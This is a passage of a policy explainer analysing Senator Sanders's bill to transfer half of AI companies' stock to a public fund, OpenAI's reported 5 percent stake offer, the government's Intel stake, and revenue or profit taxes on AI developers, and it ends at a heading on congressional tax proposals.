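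The bill therefore applies well beyond frontier developers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies the bill would affect.

A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, and the public would receive half of the AI business only. The separated businesses could not share directors or own each other's stock. Meeting the deadline would be very hard. Hewlett-Packard took about 13 months to split itself in two in 2014 and 2015, and a company covered by the bill would also have to decide whether products such as a search engine that writes its own answers belong to the AI business.

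### How the shares would change hands

The bill would require a company to issue new shares of every class, rather than hand over existing stock, until the government held half of each. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the government. The existing owners would keep their 100 shares but own only half the company. They could not vote against the transfer. They would also get no compensation, which opponents would surely challenge in court.

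By the lower of the two published counts, Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares when it closed its first day of trading at $97.17. Under the bill, it would issue another 13.4 billion. If the company's total value stayed the same, each share would be worth about $48.59 and the public would own $650 billion of stock.

Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A company that handed over too little would owe 60 percent instead of 50.

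### Votes and board seats

The fund would hold half the votes in every class of stock, including the special shares that some founders use to keep control. A founder with 60 percent of the votes would drop to 30 percent. The fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, but could not pass one alone.

Board elections could give the fund more power than that. At many companies the candidates with the most votes win, and many small shareholders do not vote, so an owner of half the stock could often fill every seat. Before the bill, Sanders promised "equal representation" on each board in an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The bill instead requires the fund to fill as many seats as its shares allow.

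A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would vote the shares and choose the directors. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. The members would include a labor representative and people with experience in managing public funds, AI, and privacy. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own stock in the companies and would have to publish the fund's votes every quarter.

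Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose proposal Sanders adapted, compare the commission to the Federal Reserve in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. The president could fire a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025 even though the same wording applied to that position.

### How money would reach citizens

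The bill would let Congress spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less the fund's running costs. The money could go to direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. For a $7 trillion fund, the limit would be about $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 a person. Congress would have to approve the spending, so the payments would not be automatic.

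It is unclear where the cash would come from. Sanders told reporters it would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. All the companies in the S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

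Supporters and reporters disagree about whether the bill would also let the fund raise cash by selling shares. Roll Call and Axios reported that the fund could not sell its stock, while Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales. The bill provides only that no payment "shall require the sale" of shares, so the commission might still be free to sell some by choice. Each sale would reduce the public's votes, so Congress should decide whether to allow sales before it relies on the proceeds.

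### What the $7 trillion estimate assumes

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, bases its $7 trillion figure on "current valuations" (those of June 2026). Neither the announcement nor the sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* lists the companies or their values. A 50 percent stake worth $7 trillion implies that the covered companies are worth $14 trillion in total.

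The best-known developers account for little of this. In June, Anthropic's latest valuation was $965 billion, according to Newsday, and OpenAI's was above $850 billion, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026). Nvidia first reached $5 trillion in October 2025. A rough reconstruction using these figures, and counting all of Nvidia as an AI business, looks like this:

| | Total value | Public half |
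|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.97 trillion | $0.48 trillion |
| OpenAI | $0.85 trillion | $0.43 trillion |
| Nvidia | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| All other businesses, to reach the estimate | $7.2 trillion | $3.6 trillion |

About half of the estimate must come from other businesses, such as the AI divisions of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Those divisions have no market price because they aren't traded separately. The estimate may also include some value twice, since Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic.

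The estimate also assumes that the companies would be worth as much after the transfer as before. Investors might pay less for a company whose directors can put other goals ahead of profit.

Sanders argues that the public cannot lose because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (quoted in Munis 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). He is right that the government would have no purchase price to lose. But if the fund lost 40 percent of its value, the annual $350 billion would fall to $210 billion, which would hurt families or schools that had come to rely on the money.

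### The moral case for public ownership

Sanders argues that AI is a public resource because developers trained their models on the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He calls this accumulated knowledge "far more valuable than oil". Federal agencies also funded much of the university research behind the technology. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that the models would be worthless without the public's data, so the public deserves a share of the returns.

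The models would also be worthless without chips, engineers and electricity. The argument supports paying the public something, but it does not show that the public should get half, or that only Americans should be paid when people all over the world wrote the training data. It also applies poorly to covered chipmakers such as Nvidia, which do not build their products from other people's writing but probably account for a large part of the $7 trillion.

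Equal payments from the Sanders fund also would not compensate the people with the clearest complaint. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The fund would pay writers the same amount as people who had never published anything.

The argument from jobs is stronger. On July 13, about 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could cause large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). A public stake would work somewhat like insurance against those losses. If AI replaced many workers, the companies' profits should rise, and the fund could pay more when people needed it most. The fund would pay little if AI disappointed investors, but fewer people would have lost their jobs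 to AI in that case.

The insurance could still fail if competition forces AI companies to lower their prices. Most of the gain would then go to the businesses that use AI to cut their wage bills, and the fund would own no part of them.

### Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as proof that a public fund can share a country's wealth. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue since 1976 and paid residents a dividend since 1982. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022 and was $1,000 in 2025. Norway's much larger fund mostly supports the national budget.

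| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the fund | State oil revenue | State oil and gas revenue | New shares in AI companies |
| Original owner | Mainly the state | The state | Private shareholders |
| What the fund owns | A wide range of investments | Thousands of companies abroad, bonds and property | AI businesses |
| Size | $91 billion | More than $2 trillion | $7 trillion (estimate) |

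Alaska's biggest oil fields lie under state land, and Norwegian law gives the state ownership of offshore oil. Companies needed public permission to drill and knew the government would take a share. AI investors put in their money without such terms. AI companies also need more private money each year for chips and data centers, and investors can put that money elsewhere, whereas an oil field cannot move.

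Sanders answers that the public contributed first in AI too, and that the companies took its contribution without agreeing on a price. Supporters could also point out that Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent and owns two-thirds of Equinor, its largest oil company, and that private companies still drill there. But Norway lets companies deduct the cost of their investments, so the state bears much of the cost of a failed well. The Sanders fund would take half of the gains from a new data center and contribute nothing to its cost.

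The comparison is weakest on risk. Alaska and Norway use unpredictable oil income to buy investments in many industries, while the Sanders fund would tie trillions of dollars of public wealth to a single industry. Its holdings would also depend heavily on one another. Nvidia invests in AI companies that use the money to buy its chips, as Prospect points out, so trouble at one company could quickly spread to the rest. A broader fund could sell some AI shares and invest in other industries, but that would weaken the public's control of the AI companies.

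### Would investors leave?

The rule on new shares would discourage investment more than the original transfer would. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, is worth $100 billion after the transfer, and the fund and the private owners each hold $50 billion of its stock. Larkspur sells $10 billion of new stock to pay for a data center and gives the fund an equal number of shares.

If the data center is worth what it cost, Larkspur is worth $110 billion. The fund owns $55 billion of that, the new investors own $10 billion, and the original private owners have $45 billion. The original owners have lost $5 billion even though the investment was sound. For them to break even, the $10 billion data center would have to add $20 billion to the company's value.

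Larkspur could avoid this by borrowing, because the bill does not tax debt. But heavy debt makes bankruptcy more likely, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company.

A start-up with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, but at $201 million it would give up half its stock. Investors would consider this years earlier, when deciding whether to fund the company.

Policy analysts who spoke to The Center Square predicted that companies would move abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a relocated company as American if its former shareholders still own most of it, or if it is still run mainly from the United States and does significant business there. It exempts companies with substantial operations in their new home country. The bill could not stop founders from starting new AI companies abroad.

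Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax paid in stock falls mainly on wealthy shareholders and leaves a company's cash available for investment. They argue that a law would be more predictable than private deals with the White House, and cite the order that forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. They are right that an unexpected tax on existing shares cannot undo past investments, but the Larkspur example shows why this reasoning does not apply to future investment. Congress could exempt stock that a company sells for cash, though the public's stake would then shrink over time.

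Axios also raises the objection that the transfer would reduce the value of ordinary people's retirement accounts and public pensions. Most households own little stock, so equal payments could leave them better off overall if the fund had enough cash to pay out. The risk is greater for pension plans that owe fixed benefits to retirees.

### Safety or growth

The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even at the expense of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Directors generally have a right to see company records, so the fund's directors could investigate a safety problem before outsiders heard of it.

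Reason (2026) objects that companies run against their own financial interests may not earn the profits the fund is supposed to share. Other critics expect the government to protect those profits too much. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that it would have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. The World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the bill from the left, makes nearly the same argument.

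The commissioners would have a legal duty to consider safety and no shares of their own to protect. Congress would be under more pressure than the commissioners, because voters would expect their payments. If delaying a dangerous model cut the fund's value by 10 percent, the fund would have $35 billion less to spend each year. Such payments matter to voters in Alaska, where Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 governor's race after promising larger dividends. Congress also writes the safety laws, so its interest in the fund could weaken regulation even if the commissioners did their jobs well. The ban on bailouts would not stop Congress from rescuing a company with other public money.

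A rule meant to protect competition could also get in the way of safety. It would bar the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule when all the fund's directors have the same goals. If a court did enforce it, the commission might be unable to make OpenAI and Anthropic delay dangerous models together. Owning half of both companies would help most with a joint delay, since neither would lose customers to the other by waiting.

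These conflicts make public ownership a poor substitute for a safety regulator. A regulator can require every developer to meet the same standard, and its budget need not depend on their share prices.

### Support and prospects

Munis reported that Sanders introduced the bill without cosponsors. PolicySoup's *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity* lists the bill as S. 4825 and shows it in the Senate Finance Committee. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that the public should own shares in AI companies but that he could not support a 50 percent stake.

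The bill cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds, but not the compulsory transfer of half their stock. The Musk statement quoted in the bill is about government checks and does not mention a fund. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier praise the goals of democratic control and shared wealth but reach a "vastly different conclusion" about how to achieve them.

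The idea is popular. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults from June 18 to 29, 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, Gizmodo reported. In a separate survey by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies corporate conduct, 65 percent of respondents thought everyone should benefit financially from the wealth AI companies create.

The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* cautions that question wording can affect such results. Support might also fall once opponents advertise the possible effect on retirement savings.

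Sanders will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. Because it is a tax bill, Democrats could try to pass it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules bar provisions that affect the budget only incidentally from such bills, so the board seats and the forced separation of AI businesses might have to be dropped. Trump could still veto the bill. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that his administration was working on a voluntary arrangement instead.

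## OpenAI's offer of shares and President Trump's interest in stakes

Thirteen days before Senator Sanders introduced his bill, President Trump said he was looking into ways for AI companies to give the public some of their stock. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed donating 5 percent of its shares to a public fund, a tenth of what Sanders's bill would require. Neither the White House nor OpenAI has announced an agreement.

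### What Trump and OpenAI have said

On June 5, a reporter on Air Force One asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies. He answered that there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He said he had discussed the idea with all the big companies and expected their leaders at the White House the following week. Asked whether Americans would get dividends, he replied, "We'll see."

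The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) cited four anonymous company sources who gave a different account, saying that some developers knew nothing of talks about government equity. Nobody had scheduled the meeting. One source guessed that Trump had spoken with only one executive, and several thought that executive was Sam Altman of OpenAI.

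Other reporting supports that guess. CNBC reported that White House officials had been discussing a donation of OpenAI stock with Altman for more than a year, as cited in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI had also publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" in an April policy paper.

The 5 percent figure comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The shares would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage. The talks were still "conceptual", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. OpenAI declined to comment, though it supports a public fund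 on the record.

Trump stated his most recent public position in a September 28 interview with TIME, saying he would not nationalize the leading AI companies. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). AI executives came to the White House the next day to sign the safety accord.

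### The Intel deal

Trump's model is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares to the Commerce Department at $20.47 each, which gave the government 9.9 percent of the company. The government paid the $8.9 billion price with money it had already awarded to Intel. About $5.7 billion was for building factories, and the rest was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

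The main terms were:

- **Control.** The government has no board seat and no special right to information, according to Intel (2025). It must vote with Intel's board on most questions that go to shareholders.
- **A warrant.** For five years the government may buy about another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip manufacturing business.
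- **Relief from earlier conditions.** Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants. The government gave up its rights to reclaim that money and to share in Intel's profits.

The last term matters for AI policy because the government gave up conditions on Intel in return for stock. The original grants had given officials some power to hold Intel to its promises. As a shareholder, the government stood to gain more if Intel succeeded but had less power to direct the company.

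The warrant, by contrast, gives Intel a reason to keep its factories, since selling them would let the government buy shares cheaply. Congress could promote safety with a similar warrant that takes effect only if a developer misses a required audit.

The administration relied on the CHIPS Act of 2022 for legal authority. Congress passed the act to subsidize chip factories, and it does not expressly provide for taking stock in companies. Intel's securities filing describes the shares as compensation for the payments and a condition of making them. OpenAI has no such grant for the government to attach a condition to, so a deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

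Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement and had risen nearly 400 percent by early July, making the government's holding worth as much as $54 billion, or $45 billion more than it paid. Trump claimed a profit of about $50 billion in June and $60 billion in September. The June figure is reasonable if the government would otherwise have given Intel the money without getting anything in return. The gain is still on paper, and more than a third of the shares went into escrow, to be released as the government pays for Secure Enclave.

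Chip stocks rose sharply over the same period, so the gain doesn't show that government ownership made Intel a better company. Other government stakes have done worse. The government lost roughly $10 billion on its shares in General Motors, which it rescued in 2009, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

### Choices in designing a stake

OpenAI's reported offer differs from the Intel deal in several ways and leaves important terms open.

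| | Intel deal | OpenAI's reported offer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 9.9 percent | 5 percent |
| What the government pays | $8.9 billion it had already awarded | Nothing |
| Voting | With the board, on most questions | Undecided |
| Who holds the shares | The Commerce Department | A public fund, with no manager chosen |
| What the company receives | Cash and relief from grant conditions | Nothing officially |

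If the government bought the shares, Congress would have to find tens of billions of dollars for each company. A donation would avoid this but dilute OpenAI's existing shareholders. If OpenAI issued new shares until the public owned 5 percent, every other owner's portion would shrink by a twentieth. The stake held by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, would fall from 26 percent to 24.7 percent. The Next Web points out that the foundation's rights of control might also need renegotiating.

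Donating the same percentage would be harder for a company with many other businesses. Five percent of a $3 trillion company is $150 billion, more than three times OpenAI's gift, and much of that value might come from advertising or online shopping. Altman's plan would need a rule for separating out the AI business, as would the Sanders bill.

Before the Intel deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government would hold non-voting shares. But the government received voting shares and promised to vote with the board, which strengthens management. If all shareholders vote, opponents of Intel's board normally need just over half the votes. With 9.9 percent committed to the board, they need more than 55 percent of the rest. Intel warned investors that the government's holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders", as quoted in TechRepublic's *US Government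 Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*. Non-voting shares would leave the balance of power between other shareholders and management unchanged.

Members of Trump's cabinet disagreed in June about who should hold the shares, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Under Bessent's plan the shares would belong to individual children, so the government would have less to gain from a rising price. But the plan would leave out adults, and Congress would have to change the law, which limits the accounts to broad, low-cost index funds. In 2025 the administration had dropped a more general plan for a wealth fund because of concern about the national debt.

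Intel got cash for its shares, but OpenAI would officially get nothing, which makes OpenAI's motive harder to judge. Officials who accept a gift from a company they regulate may feel they owe it something, even if nobody asks for a favor.

Whether a donation is voluntary also depends on what happens to a company that refuses. A former Trump aide told the Washington Examiner that AI executives have "got to play ball or he can just turn off the money". Giving up stock under that pressure would resemble paying a tax that Congress never passed.

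### Owning a company the government regulates

The government already tests OpenAI's models and buys them for the Pentagon, and it delayed the public release of GPT-5.6. If it also owned OpenAI stock, it would have a financial interest in each of those decisions. For example, if a government fund held $42.6 billion of OpenAI's shares and delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by 10 percent, the delay would cost the fund about $4.3 billion.

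That is a small amount for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. But a share price is easier for voters to follow than one company's tax payments. Trump has repeatedly cited his profit on Intel as proof of his skill and joked that he "should be a stockbroker". A president who takes credit for a rising stock has a reason to avoid decisions that would make it fall.

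The danger is greater if the government owns a stake in only one developer. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, some of Anthropic's customers presumably looked for another supplier. If the government had owned part of OpenAI, it could have profited from its own order. Anthropic would have had good reason to suspect the order's purpose, even if officials had acted only for security reasons.

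These roles already overlap closely in Lutnick's work. He negotiated other government stakes in companies and led the administration's handling of the export controls on Anthropic, Semafor reported. He also warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. His department holds the Intel shares and runs CAISI. If OpenAI's stock went to the same department, one cabinet secretary would oversee both the investment and many of the decisions that affect the stock's price.

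Altman's plan for matching donations would partly solve the problem. If a fund owned 5 percent of both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would gain or lose little when a customer moved from one to the other. But the fund would still gain from rules that help these companies as a group. It would own nothing in a start-up, or in a university project that gives its models away, so the government would have a financial reason to prefer the established developers. The government would also lose money whenever it delayed all of them.

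A shareholder can have reason to want caution because a disaster could destroy the company's value. The government already has reason to want caution without owning stock, because it must protect the people a disaster would hurt. Owning shares would mostly increase its interest in higher profits.

General Motors is an example of what could happen when the government owns shares in a company it regulates. In June 2011 a Chevrolet Volt caught fire three weeks after a government crash test, but the federal car safety agency did not announce the fire until November. The Treasury was then one of GM's largest shareholders, and House Republicans asked whether that explained the delay. The agency's head denied it, and the agency's investigation found no defect in the car. Nobody proved that ownership had influenced the agency, but it had to defend its honesty as well as its handling of the fire.

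### Possible remedies

Non-voting shares would stop officials from running the company, but the government would still profit when the share price rose. Such shares would therefore do little about the conflict of interest, which comes mainly from the government's powers as a regulator and customer.

An independent trustee would help more. After the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put three trustees in control of a stake of almost 80 percent in the company. A trustee for AI shares could vote them, decide when to sell, and refuse instructions from the White House. Congress could give the trustee a fixed term and allow removal only for misconduct, though the president might challenge those limits in court.

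Even if a fully independent trustee managed the public's OpenAI shares, officials deciding whether to delay an OpenAI model would know that the public owned them and that a delay could lower their price. To reduce the pressure on officials, the trustee could sell the shares over several years and buy a broad range of investments. The public would then gain less if OpenAI became far more valuable, and that potential gain is the reason Altman gives for the public to own shares.

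Congress could also bar any department that tests, buys or restricts AI models from holding the shares. A government stake would make it more urgent for those departments to publish the criteria they apply.

### Sharing the gains or buying protection

Altman argues that owning part of OpenAI is the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI. Trump adds a political reason, saying that if Americans benefit from AI, "they're going to like it better". Like the Sanders fund, a stake could insure against job losses and reach people who have no money to invest. These are good reasons for a public fund, but they don't justify letting a company choose the size of its own contribution.

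Some investors see the offer as public relations. One who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

The timing makes the charge about regulation plausible. The Financial Times report appeared six days after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company. But Altman first raised the idea in early 2025, more than a year before that request, so he cannot have come up with it to get GPT-5.6 released, though he may have found it more useful by the time of the report. He also wrote in the Financial Times that week that "citizens and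 their elected representatives must make the rules".

OpenAI's history gives some support to the suspicion that it wants a future rescue. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, suggested the government might provide a "backstop" for its borrowing. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. An industry source told the Washington Examiner OpenAI wanted government support so that it would not "go belly up". The newspaper did not identify the source's employer, which may compete with OpenAI.

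A 5 percent stake would probably add little to the chance of a rescue. If OpenAI failed, the fund would lose at most what its shares had been worth, and saving the company could cost much more. The government owned no stock in AIG or General Motors before it rescued them. It acted because it feared their collapse would damage the economy. A rescue of OpenAI would likewise depend mostly on how many businesses and agencies relied on its models, although a president who had promoted the stake would be embarrassed if it became worthless.

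OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by accepting terms that rule out government favors. It could offer non-voting shares to an independent trustee, support a legal ban on using public money to rescue it, and wait until Congress had passed binding safety rules. None of these terms would reduce the number of shares the public received, so a company that wanted only to share its gains would have little reason to refuse them.

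### Other developers and free-market critics

No other leading developer has publicly agreed to match OpenAI's donation. Executives at Microsoft and Meta reacted coldly in June, Semafor reported. Microsoft has two reasons to object. OpenAI might ask it to contribute, and as a large OpenAI shareholder it would bear part of OpenAI's own gift. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he had not had "a dialogue" with the White House on the subject.

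Anthropic's position is less clear than some headlines suggested. Freifeld and Alper report that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters the company and the administration had not discussed a stake, but that Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* acknowledges that the denial rests on this unnamed source. The denial also conflicts with Trump's statement that he had spoken with all the companies. In a June policy paper, Anthropic supported the broader goal and suggested investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. These accounts would not require the government to own part of Anthropic.

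Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis company Palantir, considers the dispute over 5 percent almost irrelevant. He predicts that the government will eventually nationalize the leading AI companies, whichever plan it adopts first. Trump's answer to TIME does not support that prediction.

Free-market critics doubt that a stake would work even as an investment. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that AI companies are worth so much that buying a meaningful share would be very expensive. He also expects them to pay no normal dividends "for a very long time" because they spend their money on growth. Donated stock would avoid the purchase price, but the lack of dividends would still be a problem, as it would for the Sanders fund.

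Another complaint is that the government would be choosing winners. David Sherman of io.net, which sells computing power over a decentralized network, told Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". Sherman has an interest in the matter because his company wants to take business from the large providers, but customers might well react as he fears. When the government invested in Intel, some analysts wondered whether companies would order its chips to please the president, and businesses could choose OpenAI's models over a competitor's for the same reason.

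Some Republican senators have been skeptical too. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the proposal a "head-scratcher", and John Kennedy of Louisiana said he trusted AI executives about as much as a "rest-stop bathroom". Their doubts could matter more than Trump's enthusiasm if the plan needs an act of Congress. Democrats who want the public to own part of the industry might support a donation as a start or hold out for something closer to what Sanders wants. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, told Semafor that she was also skeptical of a government stake.

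## What shares, taxes and dividends would pay the public

If Anthropic gave the public 5 percent of its stock, worth about $65 billion, a fund holding it could pay each American about $8 a year. The $7 trillion fund in the Sanders bill could pay about $820. Both figures assume that a fund pays out 4 percent of its value every year, far more than technology companies usually pay in dividends. Taxes on AI companies' revenue could bring in cash sooner, but taxes on their profits may raise little while the companies are spending heavily.

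### Payments from a public stake

Four numbers determine the yearly payment:

payment per person = company value × public share × yearly payout rate ÷ population

The payout rate is the part of the fund's value that goes to citizens each year. Assume a rate of 4 percent, a little below the Sanders bill's 5 percent limit, and a population of 340 million. If Anthropic, valued at $1.3 trillion, gave up 5 percent of its stock, the calculation would go like this:

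1. The stake would be worth $1.3 trillion × 0.05 = $65 billion.
2. If the fund sold everything and divided the money, each person would get about $190, once.
3. If the fund instead paid out 4 percent a year, it would distribute $2.6 billion, or about $8 each.

| Public holding | Value | Yearly payment per person | Payment if share prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of Anthropic | $65 billion | $8 | $4 |
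| 5 percent of every company the Sanders bill covers | $700 billion | $82 | $41 |
| 50 percent of those companies | $7 trillion | $820 | $410 |

A fund can soften the effect of falling share prices by basing its payments on its average value over several years, as Alaska does. With a five-year average, a sudden halving of the fund's value would cut the next payment by only a tenth. But if prices stayed low, the payment would fall by half within five years.

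The payout rate is the weakest assumption. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that a 5 percent dividend is about ten times what technology companies typically pay. If the companies in the Sanders fund paid 0.5 percent, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. It would have to sell stock to pay the rest of the $820.

If the fund sold 3.5 percent of its remaining shares each year, it would have about half of its original shares after 20 years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose faster than the fund's holdings shrank. But Cameron argues that the government cannot both keep its voting power and spend the proceeds from selling shares.

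### Taxing profits or revenue

In a securities filing of November 2, Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A tax on that quarter's operating profit would have raised nothing, although the company had made a profit in the previous quarter.

Taxable income can be even lower than the profit a company reports to investors. A permanent federal rule, in effect since 2025, lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel 2026) compares a business that buys a $500,000 machine with one that pays a worker the same amount over ten years. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the first business saves $105,000 in tax in the year of the purchase, while the second saves $10,500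 a year. The rule favors machines over workers, and it postpones tax on companies that buy chips for data centers.

Companies can also carry losses forward and use them to offset up to 80 percent of their taxable income in a later year. A developer that loses money for several years may owe little tax for some time after it becomes profitable.

A tax on revenue avoids this delay. A 5 percent tax would have raised $850 million from Anthropic in the third quarter. At that pace it would raise $3.4 billion a year, or $10 per American, which is slightly more than the public would get from 5 percent of Anthropic's stock.

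If Anthropic had paid the levy out of its own money, its operating loss would have grown to about $1.4 billion. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that revenue doesn't measure a company's ability to pay. Grocery stores, for example, typically keep 1 to 3 percent of their sales as profit, so a 5 percent levy would make them lose money.

Anthropic could try to pass the levy on to customers. It would need to raise prices by about 5.3 percent, without losing sales, to keep the same revenue after the levy. Some customers would then raise their own prices, so part of the levy would fall on people who never use AI. Others might switch to a model they can download and run themselves.

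### Anthropic's and OpenAI's economic plans

AI companies have published their own ideas for sharing the gains. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that AI may produce very fast growth and lasting job losses at the same time, so the main problem would be sharing wealth and no longer creating it. He wants policy to "buy time" by slowing job losses, through measures such as:

- better government data on jobs that AI replaces
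- wage insurance, which partly compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job
- tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs
- grants for training, and help in matching workers with employers

Amodei accepts that these measures could make the economy less efficient, but expects gains from AI to offset that loss. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he suggests long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it.

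The essay gives no tax rate, but Amodei has separately suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If the tax applied to all of Anthropic's revenue, it would raise about $2 billion a year at the third-quarter pace, or $6 per American.

A basic income of $1,000 a month for everyone would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. A fund paying out 4 percent a year would need $102 trillion to cover this, almost 15 times the size of the one Sanders proposes. A small levy on AI companies could contribute to a basic income, but the rest would have to come from much broader taxes.

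Anthropic (2026) released a more detailed Economic Policy Framework alongside the essay. Its proposals depend mainly on the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts that could hold AI companies' stock, with a path to covering all working-age adults; wage insurance; training grants |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits; payments to people whose benefits have run out; rules and incentives to slow job losses |
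| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly paid for by taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

The accounts come first because small investments need time to grow. If Anthropic put $190 of stock in each person's account and the stock gained 7 percent a year, it would be worth about $640 after 18 years. Anthropic acknowledges that such accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

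The new taxes might come too late. US unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933, so a government that waited for unemployment to exceed that level would be designing a tax during an economic disaster. Anthropic says it will pay its "fair share", but it is not yet ready to advocate any particular tax for that situation. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of Anthropic's proposals, the company has committed $350 million to two related programs, with $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship program.

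OpenAI's plan starts with Social Security, which employers and workers fund through taxes on wages. Those taxes would bring in less if AI replaced workers. OpenAI suggests relying more on capital, through higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the wealthiest investors, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). The plan also mentions targeted measures on lasting profits from AI and "taxes related to automated labor".

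Fortune (2026) reported that the same plan includes a four-day work week without a pay cut and the public wealth fund that OpenAI later discussed with the White House. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the plan, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI is offering research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models.

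Both companies have agreed in principle to pay more, but this costs them nothing until Congress sets a rate. Neither replied when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the AI taxes that members of Congress had proposed.

### Tax proposals in Congress

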